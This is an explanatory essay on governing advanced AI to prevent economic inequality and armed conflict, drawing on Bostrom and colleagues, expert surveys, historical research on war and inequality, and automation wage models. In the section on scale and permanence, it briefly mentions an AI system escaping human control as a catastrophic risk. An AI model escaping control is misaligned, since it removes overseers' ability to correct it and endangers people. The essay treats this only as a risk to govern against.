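# Preventing economic disparity and armed conflict as goals for the long-term governance of advanced AI

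## What does it mean to govern AI so as to prevent inequality and war?

The long-term governance of artificial intelligence consists of the laws, institutions and agreements meant to keep working as AI becomes much more capable. Two of its many proposed goals concern relations between people more than the machines themselves. One is to prevent the wealth from AI from collecting in a few hands or a few countries. The other is to prevent wars, between states or within them, that are fought over AI or caused by it.

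"Governance" here has the broad sense used in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), a paper from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It covers both the actions of states and the norms and arrangements that come from technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations. Examples include a tax law, a treaty on military AI, and the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away a share of any profits above a very high threshold.

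Long-term governance must also be durable, which is difficult. A tax on wages can pay for schools and pensions as long as most income comes from wages, but it would raise little if machines did most of the work. An arms agreement that takes ten years to negotiate may cover weapons that nobody builds any more. Bostrom and colleagues expect such problems because old agreements may weaken during very rapid change, and states usually need years or decades to work out new ones.

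### How advanced is "advanced"?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes three ways a system could qualify. It could do everything human scientists do to develop another transformative technology. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Or it could be a surveillance or military technology powerful enough to cause a change of that size on its own. Because the definition depends on a system's effect, one that greatly speeds up science but is useless at everything else might still be transformative. Readers tend to imagine too small a change, so *What Open Philanthropy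 Means by "Transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser) charts six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. In these charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than the changes around the Black Death or the two world wars.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how to test for it. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues take a well-educated adult as the standard and give AI systems the tests psychologists use on people, with a score of 100% meaning AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems measured by 2025 failed this standard because it requires parity in every main ability, and they were very poor at some, such as storing long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman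 Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the standard itself, arguing that human thinking is not general either. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does but disagree on whether it is AGI, which is a good reason not to make a treaty or a tax depend on the word.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. It matters to governance because it is physical, expensive and located in a particular place, so a government can tax it, count it, refuse to export it, or bomb it.

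In late 2026 AI is far ahead of most people at some kinds of work and behind them at others. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who worked with its model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which reported the announcement, leaves open whether such ability extends far beyond mathematics and programming. AI is also speeding up its own development. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March, though the rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent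 eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for this pace and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages, the transformation has not happened yet, but institutions that need a decade to adapt may have less time than that.

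### Good in total, or good for nearly everyone

People often hope that AI will be an "aggregate good", which can mean either that total gains exceed total harms (net gain) or that nearly everyone is better off (shared gain). To illustrate the difference, consider five people who each start with an income of 10. Then AI arrives, one of them, A, owns it, and the other four lose half their income.

| | Before AI | After AI | After AI and a transfer |
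|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 76 |
| B, C, D and E, each | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 50 | 120 | 120 |

A gains 90 and the others lose 20 between them, for a net gain of 70. Average income rises from 10 to 24, but four of the five people are poorer, so the gain is not shared. The last column shows that the problem is distribution. If A gives 6 to each of the others, all five have more than they started with, and A is still more than seven times as rich as before. But nothing in the example requires A to do this. Economists have long distinguished changes in which the winners could compensate the losers from changes in which they do, and much of the policy debate about AI concerns the difference between the two.

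Whether there is even a net gain depends on whether one adds up income or the good that income does. A common rough assumption is that doubling a person's income does the same good whether that person is rich or poor. On that assumption, A's tenfold rise is worth about 3.3 doublings, but the other four people's incomes each halve, which cancels out four doublings. The total good falls, although total income more than doubles. If the other four incomes fell only from 10 to 8, both totals would rise, but four people out of five would still be worse off.

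Adding up incomes can obscure the harm of war in the same way. If E dies in a war over AI and the survivors grow rich enough, total income rises. Someone who cares only about net monetary gain must object to a war that destroys more than AI adds, but may not object to a smaller one. Shared gain is a stricter standard on both inequality and war, since people whom a war kills or ruins do not come out ahead. It still allows some people to lose something. Any large economic change causes someone to lose a business or a privileged position, and a rule that gave each such person a veto would forbid changes like the building of the railways as well as wars.

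### What Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask of policy

The paper by Bostrom and colleagues is the fullest early attempt to say what AI governance should aim for. They assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence will arrive this century, and ask which qualities of policy would then matter more than they do now. They sort these desirable qualities, which they call desiderata, into four groups.

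Efficiency concerns the total benefit from AI. Progress should be reasonably quick, AI should behave as its makers intend, and somebody should be able to take drastic steps when they are needed to prevent a catastrophe. Political systems should also get through the transition without large losses from disorder. Allocation concerns how the benefit is shared, which is the subject of most of the argument about inequality. Population concerns new beings, especially digital minds that may be able to suffer. People could copy such minds so fast that average income falls towards subsistence or the copies outvote everybody else. Process concerns the people who make decisions, who need wisdom, technical understanding, the capacity to act quickly, and rules they can change when circumstances change.

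Under allocation, the central demand is universal benefit, which means that everybody alive at the transition gets some share of what it yields. The argument is that if superintelligence could go disastrously wrong, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of the risk without having been asked, so fairness requires that she receive a commensurate part of the benefit if things go well. The word "commensurate" is important because a share can be too small to make up for a loss. In the five-person case, A could give the others 1 each, and they would still have only 6 where they once had 10. Universal benefit sets a minimum share but doesn't limit how much more those at the top may receive, and a low enough minimum would not deliver shared gain.

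Bostrom and colleagues argue for a direction in which people should change the weight they give to economic equality, wherever they start. They don't try to prove that equality matters, because people will go on disagreeing about that. This is why the paper's subtitle refers to a "vector field", the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Let *X* be the weight that someone now gives to equality and *Y* the special circumstances of superintelligence. The paper claims that in those circumstances the person should give equality a new weight, *f<sub>Y</sub>*(*X*). In the simplest case, the function adds a fixed amount to *X*, so an egalitarian and a believer in the minimal state move in the same direction and remain as far apart as they were. The method works only if the arrows show some pattern, because *f* would be just a lookup table if each ideology needed its own adjustment.

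There are three reasons for policy to move towards more sharing. The first is the argument from risk, which appeals to people who care about fairness. The second is self-interest. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence, and an extra dollar is worth less to a person the richer that person is, so most people would benefit from agreeing beforehand on a kind of insurance that pays everyone no matter who wins. The third is the low cost. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of it would pay every human being $40,000 a year. At that price, even slight concern for strangers would be enough, so what matters most is that the rich have some.

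These reasons have not aged equally well. The insurance argument depends on uncertainty about who will win, and there is less of it in 2026 than in 2018. A few companies are visibly ahead, so their owners have less reason to insure themselves against losing. The argument from cost is only as reliable as its growth forecast. The argument from risk depends on neither and seems the strongest of the three, although it persuades only people who already accept that those who impose a danger owe something to those who bear it. The paper's arguments support redistribution but cannot determine how much, so a government that accepts all of them still has to decide the amount.

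War belongs in the efficiency group because it is a coordination failure, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view but all end up worse off than if they had kept to an agreement. Bostrom and colleagues describe developers who neglect safety because each wants to be first, countries that drop protections because their competitors have, and cheap weapons of mass destruction that only a very strict common regime could contain. They do not list war by name, though they want to avoid losses from "chaos and conflict". War still belongs on the list because fighting destroys lives and property that both sides could have kept, had they been able to settle beforehand on something like the terms that the fighting produced.

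One of their remedies shows that the two goals may conflict. They write that, to prevent a catastrophic coordination failure, it could make sense to prefer a path on which one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to overpower all others, and uses it to stabilise the world. Under allocation, they treat the same advantage as a danger, because its holder might come to own and control nearly everything. A single dominant power could end war between states but leave everyone else with only what it chose to give them.

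### Kinds of inequality and kinds of conflict

"Inequality" can refer to income (what a person receives in a year), wealth (what a person owns), or power (the ability to decide what happens to oneself and others). These can change separately, and power is only loosely related to money. A ruler could pay every citizen the same generous allowance without being accountable to any of them. AI might make that easier. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated policing and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or the wider elite.

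Labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital such as shares, land and machines. Suppose a country earns 100 and pays 60 of it in wages, so its labour share is 60%. AI then doubles national income to 200. If wages rise to 80, the labour share falls to 40%, but workers are a third richer. If wages fall to 50, the labour share falls to 25% and workers are poorer even though national income has doubled. A falling labour share therefore does not by itself show that anyone has become poorer. It does tend to increase inequality, because capital income has always been more concentrated than wages, but this tendency would weaken if more people owned capital.

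Inequality can also fall within a country without falling between countries, and vice versa. A country that led in AI might adopt a policy of dividing the profits fairly among its own citizens but send nothing abroad, which would do nothing for people in poorer countries. A poorer country might catch up in average income because a few hundred of its residents had become extremely rich.

Armed conflict also comes in several kinds, which have different causes and which AI could affect differently. War between great powers, the few states with the strongest armed forces, is rare, but it could kill the most people because most of these states have nuclear weapons. Other interstate wars are fought between smaller powers, or between a great power and a weaker country. Civil war, in which a government fights an organised group inside its own borders, has been the most common kind since 1945. A contest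 over who leads in AI mainly concerns the great powers, while the effects of mass unemployment, or of a government no longer needing its citizens' taxes, would be felt first inside a country.

Deterrence has been the main protection against war between nuclear powers. A state refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation to do it more harm than the attack could do it good. This requires that the threat of retaliation be believable and that the ability to retaliate survive a first strike. If one state came to believe that its AI could find and destroy the other's missiles before launch, the threat of retaliation would deter it much less, even if that belief were wrong.

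## Why are inequality and war singled out among the risks of advanced AI?

Few people who rank the dangers of AI put both inequality and war at the top. Experts rate weapons and the concentration of power among the gravest risks, but they rate others about as highly. In surveys, officials tend to rank inequality low or are not asked about it. The case for singling out inequality and war rests mostly on arguments about what kind of problems they are, and some of those arguments are much better than others.

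### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The researchers recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 risks, the experts judged the severity only of those they claimed to know about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming that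 they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The experts rated inequality and unemployment as a separate risk. It was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with practical measures it was one of only five that stayed above 10%, at 11%. The experts expected inequality to remain about as dangerous as weapons after such measures.

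Neither goal matches a single entry on the list of 24 risks. War has no entry of its own, and the weapons category covers both a lone criminal writing malware and a state building autonomous weapons. Inequality appears twice, because the definition of power centralisation also mentions it. The scale also puts very different harms on the same level. If AI cost a billion people a little over $100 each, that would count as catastrophic, as would a war that killed a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent. They add that experts may picture an attack more readily than a slow social change, which would probably make the figures for inequality too low.

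The percentages are beliefs, because nobody can look back over many five-year periods with advanced AI and count the catastrophes. The averages also hide disagreement, which was sharpest about the worst outcomes. If a fifth of a panel answered 70% and everyone else answered 5%, the average would be 18%, even though nobody gave that answer. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation, 12% to 25%, shows how far the average might move with a different set of similar experts. It would be just as narrow if the experts were all wrong in the same direction.

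The survey's risk estimates may well be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists have often given higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records. A one-point gap between weapons and inequality means very little. The rough order is more useful, and it puts weapons and concentrated power near the top, along with dangerous capabilities and competitive races.

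### People closer to policy

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, invited 350 people who work on national security to take a survey and received 111 completed responses between April and July 2026. All respondents lived in the US, and 87% had worked for its government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports which threats to US national security they placed in their top three. Misuse of AI by adversaries, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, came first with 72%, followed by automated disinformation with 51%. Weaknesses in the security of AI systems drew 39%, and the same share chose the gradual surrender of human agency to AI. Inequality was not among these leading answers, as might be expected from a question about national security. IST also recruited through professional networks, so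 the ranking may not represent even American practitioners.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, surveyed experts on both subjects, but in unequal depth. It received 362 responses between April and June 2026, mostly from North Americans. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that respondents believed putting AI into military systems makes conflict between great powers more likely. Their *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that 68% expected productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or to a small number of private actors. Their fuller account says a little over 50% expected the gains to go to a few in the most developed economies. The larger figure seems to combine two answers. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, also let respondents name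 labour market disruption as a source of instability, but it did not ask whether incomes within countries would become more unequal.

An older survey asked directly about both inequality and war. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,028 responses from elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships, collected in 2022 and 2023. Of these officials, 56% expected AI to raise the probability of a great power war by 2050, though 24% did not know. Only 38% expected it to increase inequality in their own community, while 10% expected a decrease and 32% expected no effect. Far more were worried about surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). Over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and the survey predates most of AI's recent progress, so the answers are better evidence of political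 attitudes than of what AI will do.

People may care about how money is distributed without using the word "inequality". In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, job loss was among the most common fears about AI, along with loss of control and misuse (GZERO Media, 2026). Someone who fears losing a job to a machine is worried about who will get the money from the machine's work. People in rich countries were generally more pessimistic than people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil, where many hope that AI will bring growth and opportunity.

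### Statements by governments, the UN and the pope

Pope Leo XIV has raised both dangers together. His first encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is mainly about AI. *Pope Leo warns of AI fueling warfare in first major theological document* (Lamb, 2026) reports that he wants control of AI taken out of the hands "of a few", resources distributed more fairly, jobs protected, and very strict ethical limits on AI in war. He also opposes leaving the ownership of AI data entirely to private companies, according to *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026). At the United Nations in September, his secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, repeated the warning about control by a select few.

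At the UN, states have mostly handled AI's effects on inequality and war separately. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development that called for closing gaps between and within countries but covered only non-military AI. It took up military AI and international peace in another resolution that December. In August 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that they warned the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people on their own.

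Some officials reject the concern. US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings. President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and argued that the US must keep its lead over China, according to IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026). Trump later softened this, and Reuters reported in November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the US far behind China. But by treating the lead over China as so important, Trump accepts that AI could change the balance of power, which is also the starting point for fears of a war over AI.

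### Scale, permanence and the limits of markets

One reason to single out inequality and war is their scale. The Second World War killed around 70 million people, and a war between nuclear powers could kill more. Inequality would usually harm each person less, but it could affect nearly everyone who works for a living. Scale alone does not distinguish these two risks, however, because an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control might kill as many people as a war.

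The damage may also be hard to undo. Deaths are irreversible, but buildings and factories can often be rebuilt. Donald Davis and David Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), found that most of the Japanese cities that American bombers had devastated regained their relative size within about 15 years. Inequality has also fallen before, in most rich countries between the First World War and the 1970s and in much of Latin America in the 2000s. One expert in the Delphi study thought that AI would be different because the companies that develop it are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which then strengthen their position. Rich owners can also use their money to gain political influence and block taxes. But they could do this in 1910 too, and inequality still fell in the decades that followed, so the argument works only if AI also weakens whatever overcame their influence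 then.

People also cannot rely on markets to correct either harm. Economists call a market outcome inefficient when some change could make one person better off without making anyone worse off. In the five-person example, no transfer can help the other four without making A poorer, so the outcome may be efficient and changing it takes a political decision. In the case of war, no authority above states can enforce a bargain between them, and a government that gave up military AI alone would be vulnerable to rivals that kept it.

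A single state can do more about inequality than about war. It can tax and transfer income within its borders, although companies may respond by moving profits abroad. But it cannot tax an AI company that earns and keeps its money in another country. International agreement is therefore essential for preventing war and narrowing the gaps between countries, but only helpful for narrowing the gaps within them. Climate change also requires states to act together, so the need for cooperation does not set inequality and war apart from other risks either.

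A better reason is that both dangers would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted. The owners could still keep all the proceeds, and a government could still order an attack. Saeri and colleagues point out that technical safeguards inside a model cannot settle questions of market structure and distribution, which belong to competition policy, labour protection and government. Better engineering could, however, greatly reduce other risks, such as unreliable systems and accidental falsehoods. Inequality and war therefore suit long-term governance in particular, because they would still need governing after AI had been made safe.

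### Does inequality lead to war?

The most ambitious reason for pairing the goals is that if inequality and war each make the other worse, progress on one would help with both. Pope Leo made a general claim of this sort at an audience in November 2026, warning that development which is "neither equitable nor respectful of creation" endangers peace, according to Angelus News' *Pope Leo says economic imbalances are a growing threat to world peace* (2026).

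Whether inequality predicts civil war depends on which kind of inequality is measured. James Fearon and David Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), studied the civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 and found no clear link with income inequality between individuals within a country. Poverty, political instability and mountainous terrain, which make it easier to raise and hide a rebel force, were better predictors. Such results persuaded many researchers that grievances could not explain much, since nearly every country has people who are poor and angry but few countries are in civil war at any given time.

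Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch challenged this view in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011). Horizontal inequality is inequality between groups, such as ethnic or religious communities. They mapped where ethnic groups lived and used local estimates of economic output to compare each group's wealth with its country's average. In very unequal countries, groups that were much richer or much poorer than average fought more often than groups near the middle. A plausible explanation is that a poor group with a common identity already has leaders, a territory and somebody to blame, which poor individuals scattered across a country lack, while a rich group may fight because it no longer wants to share its wealth.

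This is a correlation, and the method works badly for groups that live dispersed among others. Political exclusion also matters a great deal. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) found that groups shut out of national government were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power. Still, the research suggests which effects of AI to worry about. AI could destroy the same number of jobs in two countries. In one, the people who lose work might be accountants and programmers in every city. In the other, they might mostly belong to a minority in one region, while people from another group own the data centres and run the government. Average inequality could rise equally in both, but the second country would have much more reason to fear civil war.

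The evidence that inequality leads to wars between states is thinner. The British economist J. A. Hobson argued in *Imperialism* (1902) that when workers are too poor to buy what industry makes, rich investors look for opportunities abroad and push their governments into conquest. Thomas Hauner, Branko Milanovic and Suresh Naidu found some support for this in *Inequality, Foreign Investment, and Imperialism* (2017). Before 1914, inequality in the main belligerent countries was very high, the rich put more of their wealth abroad, and larger foreign holdings were associated with greater military mobilisation. But this evidence comes from a handful of countries before one war, and alliances, nationalism and an arms race also contributed to that war. It shows that Hobson's mechanism is possible but doesn't establish that inequality caused the war.

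### Does war increase inequality?

The largest wars of the twentieth century came with a fall in inequality, which contradicts the idea that inequality and war make each other worse.

Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries. They found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates far more than countries that did not. In the US, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Extending the vote to poorer people had much less effect by itself. Scheve and Stasavage explain the wartime increases by an argument about fairness, that if the state forced poor men to fight while rich men stayed at home and profited from war contracts, the rich owed something in return. Supporters of high taxes on the rich called them the "conscription of wealth".

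In *The Great Leveler* (2017), which covers history from the Stone Age onwards, Walter Scheidel argues that four kinds of violent shock have produced nearly all large reductions in inequality: mass-mobilisation warfare, revolution, the collapse of states, and plague. In Japan, the richest 1%'s share of income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. Most earlier wars had no such effect, because small armies fought them and the winners kept the plunder.

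War is probably not the whole explanation. Top incomes also lost ground in Sweden, which was neutral in both world wars, and after 1917 many governments made concessions to workers because they feared a revolution like Russia's. Civil wars tend to increase inequality for a time. *Violent Conflict and Inequality* (Bircan, Brück and Vothknecht, 2017) found that it rose during internal conflicts, peaked about five years after they ended, and then fell back. War can therefore raise or lower inequality, and a policy that preserves peace will not automatically reduce it.

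If taxes on the rich rose because millions of ordinary people fought, as Scheve and Stasavage argue, then a war fought by machines and a few specialists would give ordinary people no similar claim to higher taxes on the rich. They could suffer the destruction of war without any reduction in inequality. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, links the rise and decline of mass armies to technology. Railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies in the nineteenth century, and accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. AI might reduce the need for mass armies further, but this is not certain. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones on an enormous scale and have still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

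### If states need fewer workers and soldiers

Workers and soldiers have often had influence because rulers needed them. In August 1980, strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard in Poland forced a communist government to accept an independent trade union. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed partly because a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A government that used machines for this work would not have faced either refusal.

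Jan Kulveit and colleagues generalized this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy, pay taxes, fight and take part in culture. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these tasks, competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with it. Each replacement makes sense by itself, but together they remove the pressure that people can apply by striking, withholding their money or refusing orders. The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that draws its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. This could happen without a coup or an AI malfunction, and it could be permanent.

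If the argument is right, inequality and war are more closely linked than the historical evidence alone suggests. People without leverage would find it harder both to demand a share of the wealth from AI and to stop a war. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who must fight and pay for a war will hesitate to begin one. That restraint would weaken if citizens no longer had to do either.

The nearest thing to a test comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments need relatively little from their citizens. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that states that relied heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil or minerals did not generally make them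 more authoritarian. Many oil states were autocratic before they found oil. The comparison with advanced AI is also imperfect, since even an oil state needs human police, soldiers and officials.

A common reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that political rights do not depend on usefulness. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians in democracies compete hard for their votes. This is limited evidence, because pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves. Another reply is that people could keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies or by having AI systems represent their interests. That might work for those who own enough, but it assumes widespread ownership, which does not exist yet. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics tend to answer concerns about one institution by relying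 on another. They expect the state to restrain the companies and voters to restrain the state, without explaining what happens if all of these weaken at once.

If AI reduces the need for workers and soldiers, some of the protections people now have may weaken, but not necessarily all of them, because laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a while. Norway had universal suffrage by 1913, more than half a century before it discovered its large offshore oil fields, and it used the oil money to build a public fund and remained a democracy. Countries where a small group already held power when the oil arrived have mostly done worse. If AI follows the same pattern, people have a better chance of securing a share of its wealth, and a say over its military use, while employers and armies still need them.

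## How could AI widen inequality within a country?

How long employers will need people depends on how much of the work machines can do. Few machines take over a whole job at once. A secretary in 1975 typed letters, kept files, and answered and screened telephone calls. Word processors took over some of the typing but, at least for a while, left the rest of the job to the secretary. Economists therefore usually analyse automation task by task.

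### Wages when machines take over tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known model of this kind. Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats it as the main bridge from older research on automation to research on AI. A machine that takes over a task displaces the workers who did it, which pushes wages down. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things, and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks may also appear.

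Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks and buys software that does half of their work. If sales stay the same, it needs only 50 clerks. If cheaper policies double its sales, it needs 100 again, but if sales grow by only a fifth, it needs 60. It might then hire another 15 people to check the software's decisions. Acemoglu and Restrepo have pointed out that workers fare worst when the machines that replace them are only slightly cheaper than they are, because prices then fall very little.

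Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend the model to machines that may eventually do everything. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs for each task. As AI improves, machines move up the ranking. The tasks complement each other, so a great deal of one is of little use without enough of the others. A unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital as long as

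*K* / *L* > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. In one illustration there is ten times as much capital as labour, so labour stops being scarce when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. The model's equations then give these figures:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
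| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold while machines take over the first 83% of tasks. Human work is the bottleneck during this time, so its value rises as machines produce more. Wages then fall by about 85% while machines take over another 8% of tasks. Workers crowd into the few tasks left, and past a certain point some must compete with machines for the same work, where nobody will pay them more than a machine costs. Workers end up earning what they would have earned without machines, in an economy that produces 11 times as much.

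The exact numbers depend on strong assumptions, but they show why rising wages are poor evidence that automation will keep benefiting workers. Someone who studied this economy when machines could do 80% of tasks would have seen almost nothing but gains.

The illustration also holds the amount of capital fixed. But automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and the additional machines make labour scarcer again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. They can rise forever if the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit and enough very complex tasks remain. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh also simulate a case in which AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, such as office work, but the rest are much harder to automate. Wages collapse at first and recover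 once investment has caught up, which may be too late for workers who were 55 when wages fell.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a scenario in which full automation takes 20 years, economic growth eventually reaches 18% a year, and the labour share falls dramatically. These results depend on an assumed distribution of task complexity, which nobody has measured. If AI also automated research, the resulting productivity growth could raise wages along with the returns to capital. People might also insist on human priests and judges, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

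### Why more capital can mean a smaller share for labour

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how easily employers can replace one with the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using capital and employers respond by using 2% more capital per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5.

The elasticity, *σ*, determines what happens to the labour share as capital accumulates. Let *r* be the return on a unit of capital and *w* the wage. In a competitive market, 1% more capital per worker lowers *r* relative to *w* by about 1/*σ* per cent, so the ratio of capital income to labour income, *rK*/*wL*, changes by about 1 − 1/*σ* per cent. If *σ* is 0.5, the relative return falls by about 2%, more than the increase in capital, so labour's share rises. If *σ* is 2, the relative return falls by only about 0.5%, so labour's share falls.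 If *σ* is 1, the shares stay the same.

If a country with a labour share of 60% quadruples its capital while its workforce and technology stay the same, the effect on the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The share rises to 86% if the elasticity is 0.5 and falls to 43% if it is 2. Wages slightly more than double in the first case and rise by 40% in the second.

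Automation can take away the rise in wages as well, because it displaces workers while capital grows. In the following example, output triples and the labour share falls from 60% to 20%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Total wages | 60 | 60 |
| Total capital income | 40 | 240 |
| Income of the group that owns 70% of the capital | 28 | 168 |

Total wages do not change, but the large owners' income rises from less than half of total wages to nearly three times total wages. If the workers owned the other 30% of the capital, their total income would rise from 72 to 132, but their share of national income would fall from 72% to 44%.

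Economists argued about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor long before the recent advances in AI. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars or taxes interrupt the process. Growing fortunes increase capital's share of income only if the elasticity is above one. Most estimates put it well below one, which is why many economists rejected the claim, as Albrecht explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*

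In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell accepts this criticism of Piketty's history but expects AI to make Piketty right about the future. The essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the US. A carpenter with two hands gains little from a third hammer, but a robot that can swing a hammer doesn't need the carpenter, so a millionth robot might be nearly as useful as the first. The old estimates don't show whether this will happen, because they come from an economy whose machines needed people to run them.

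### Who owns the capital

Wealth is much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, which 42% of Americans did not own at all in 2022. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest Gini coefficient ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

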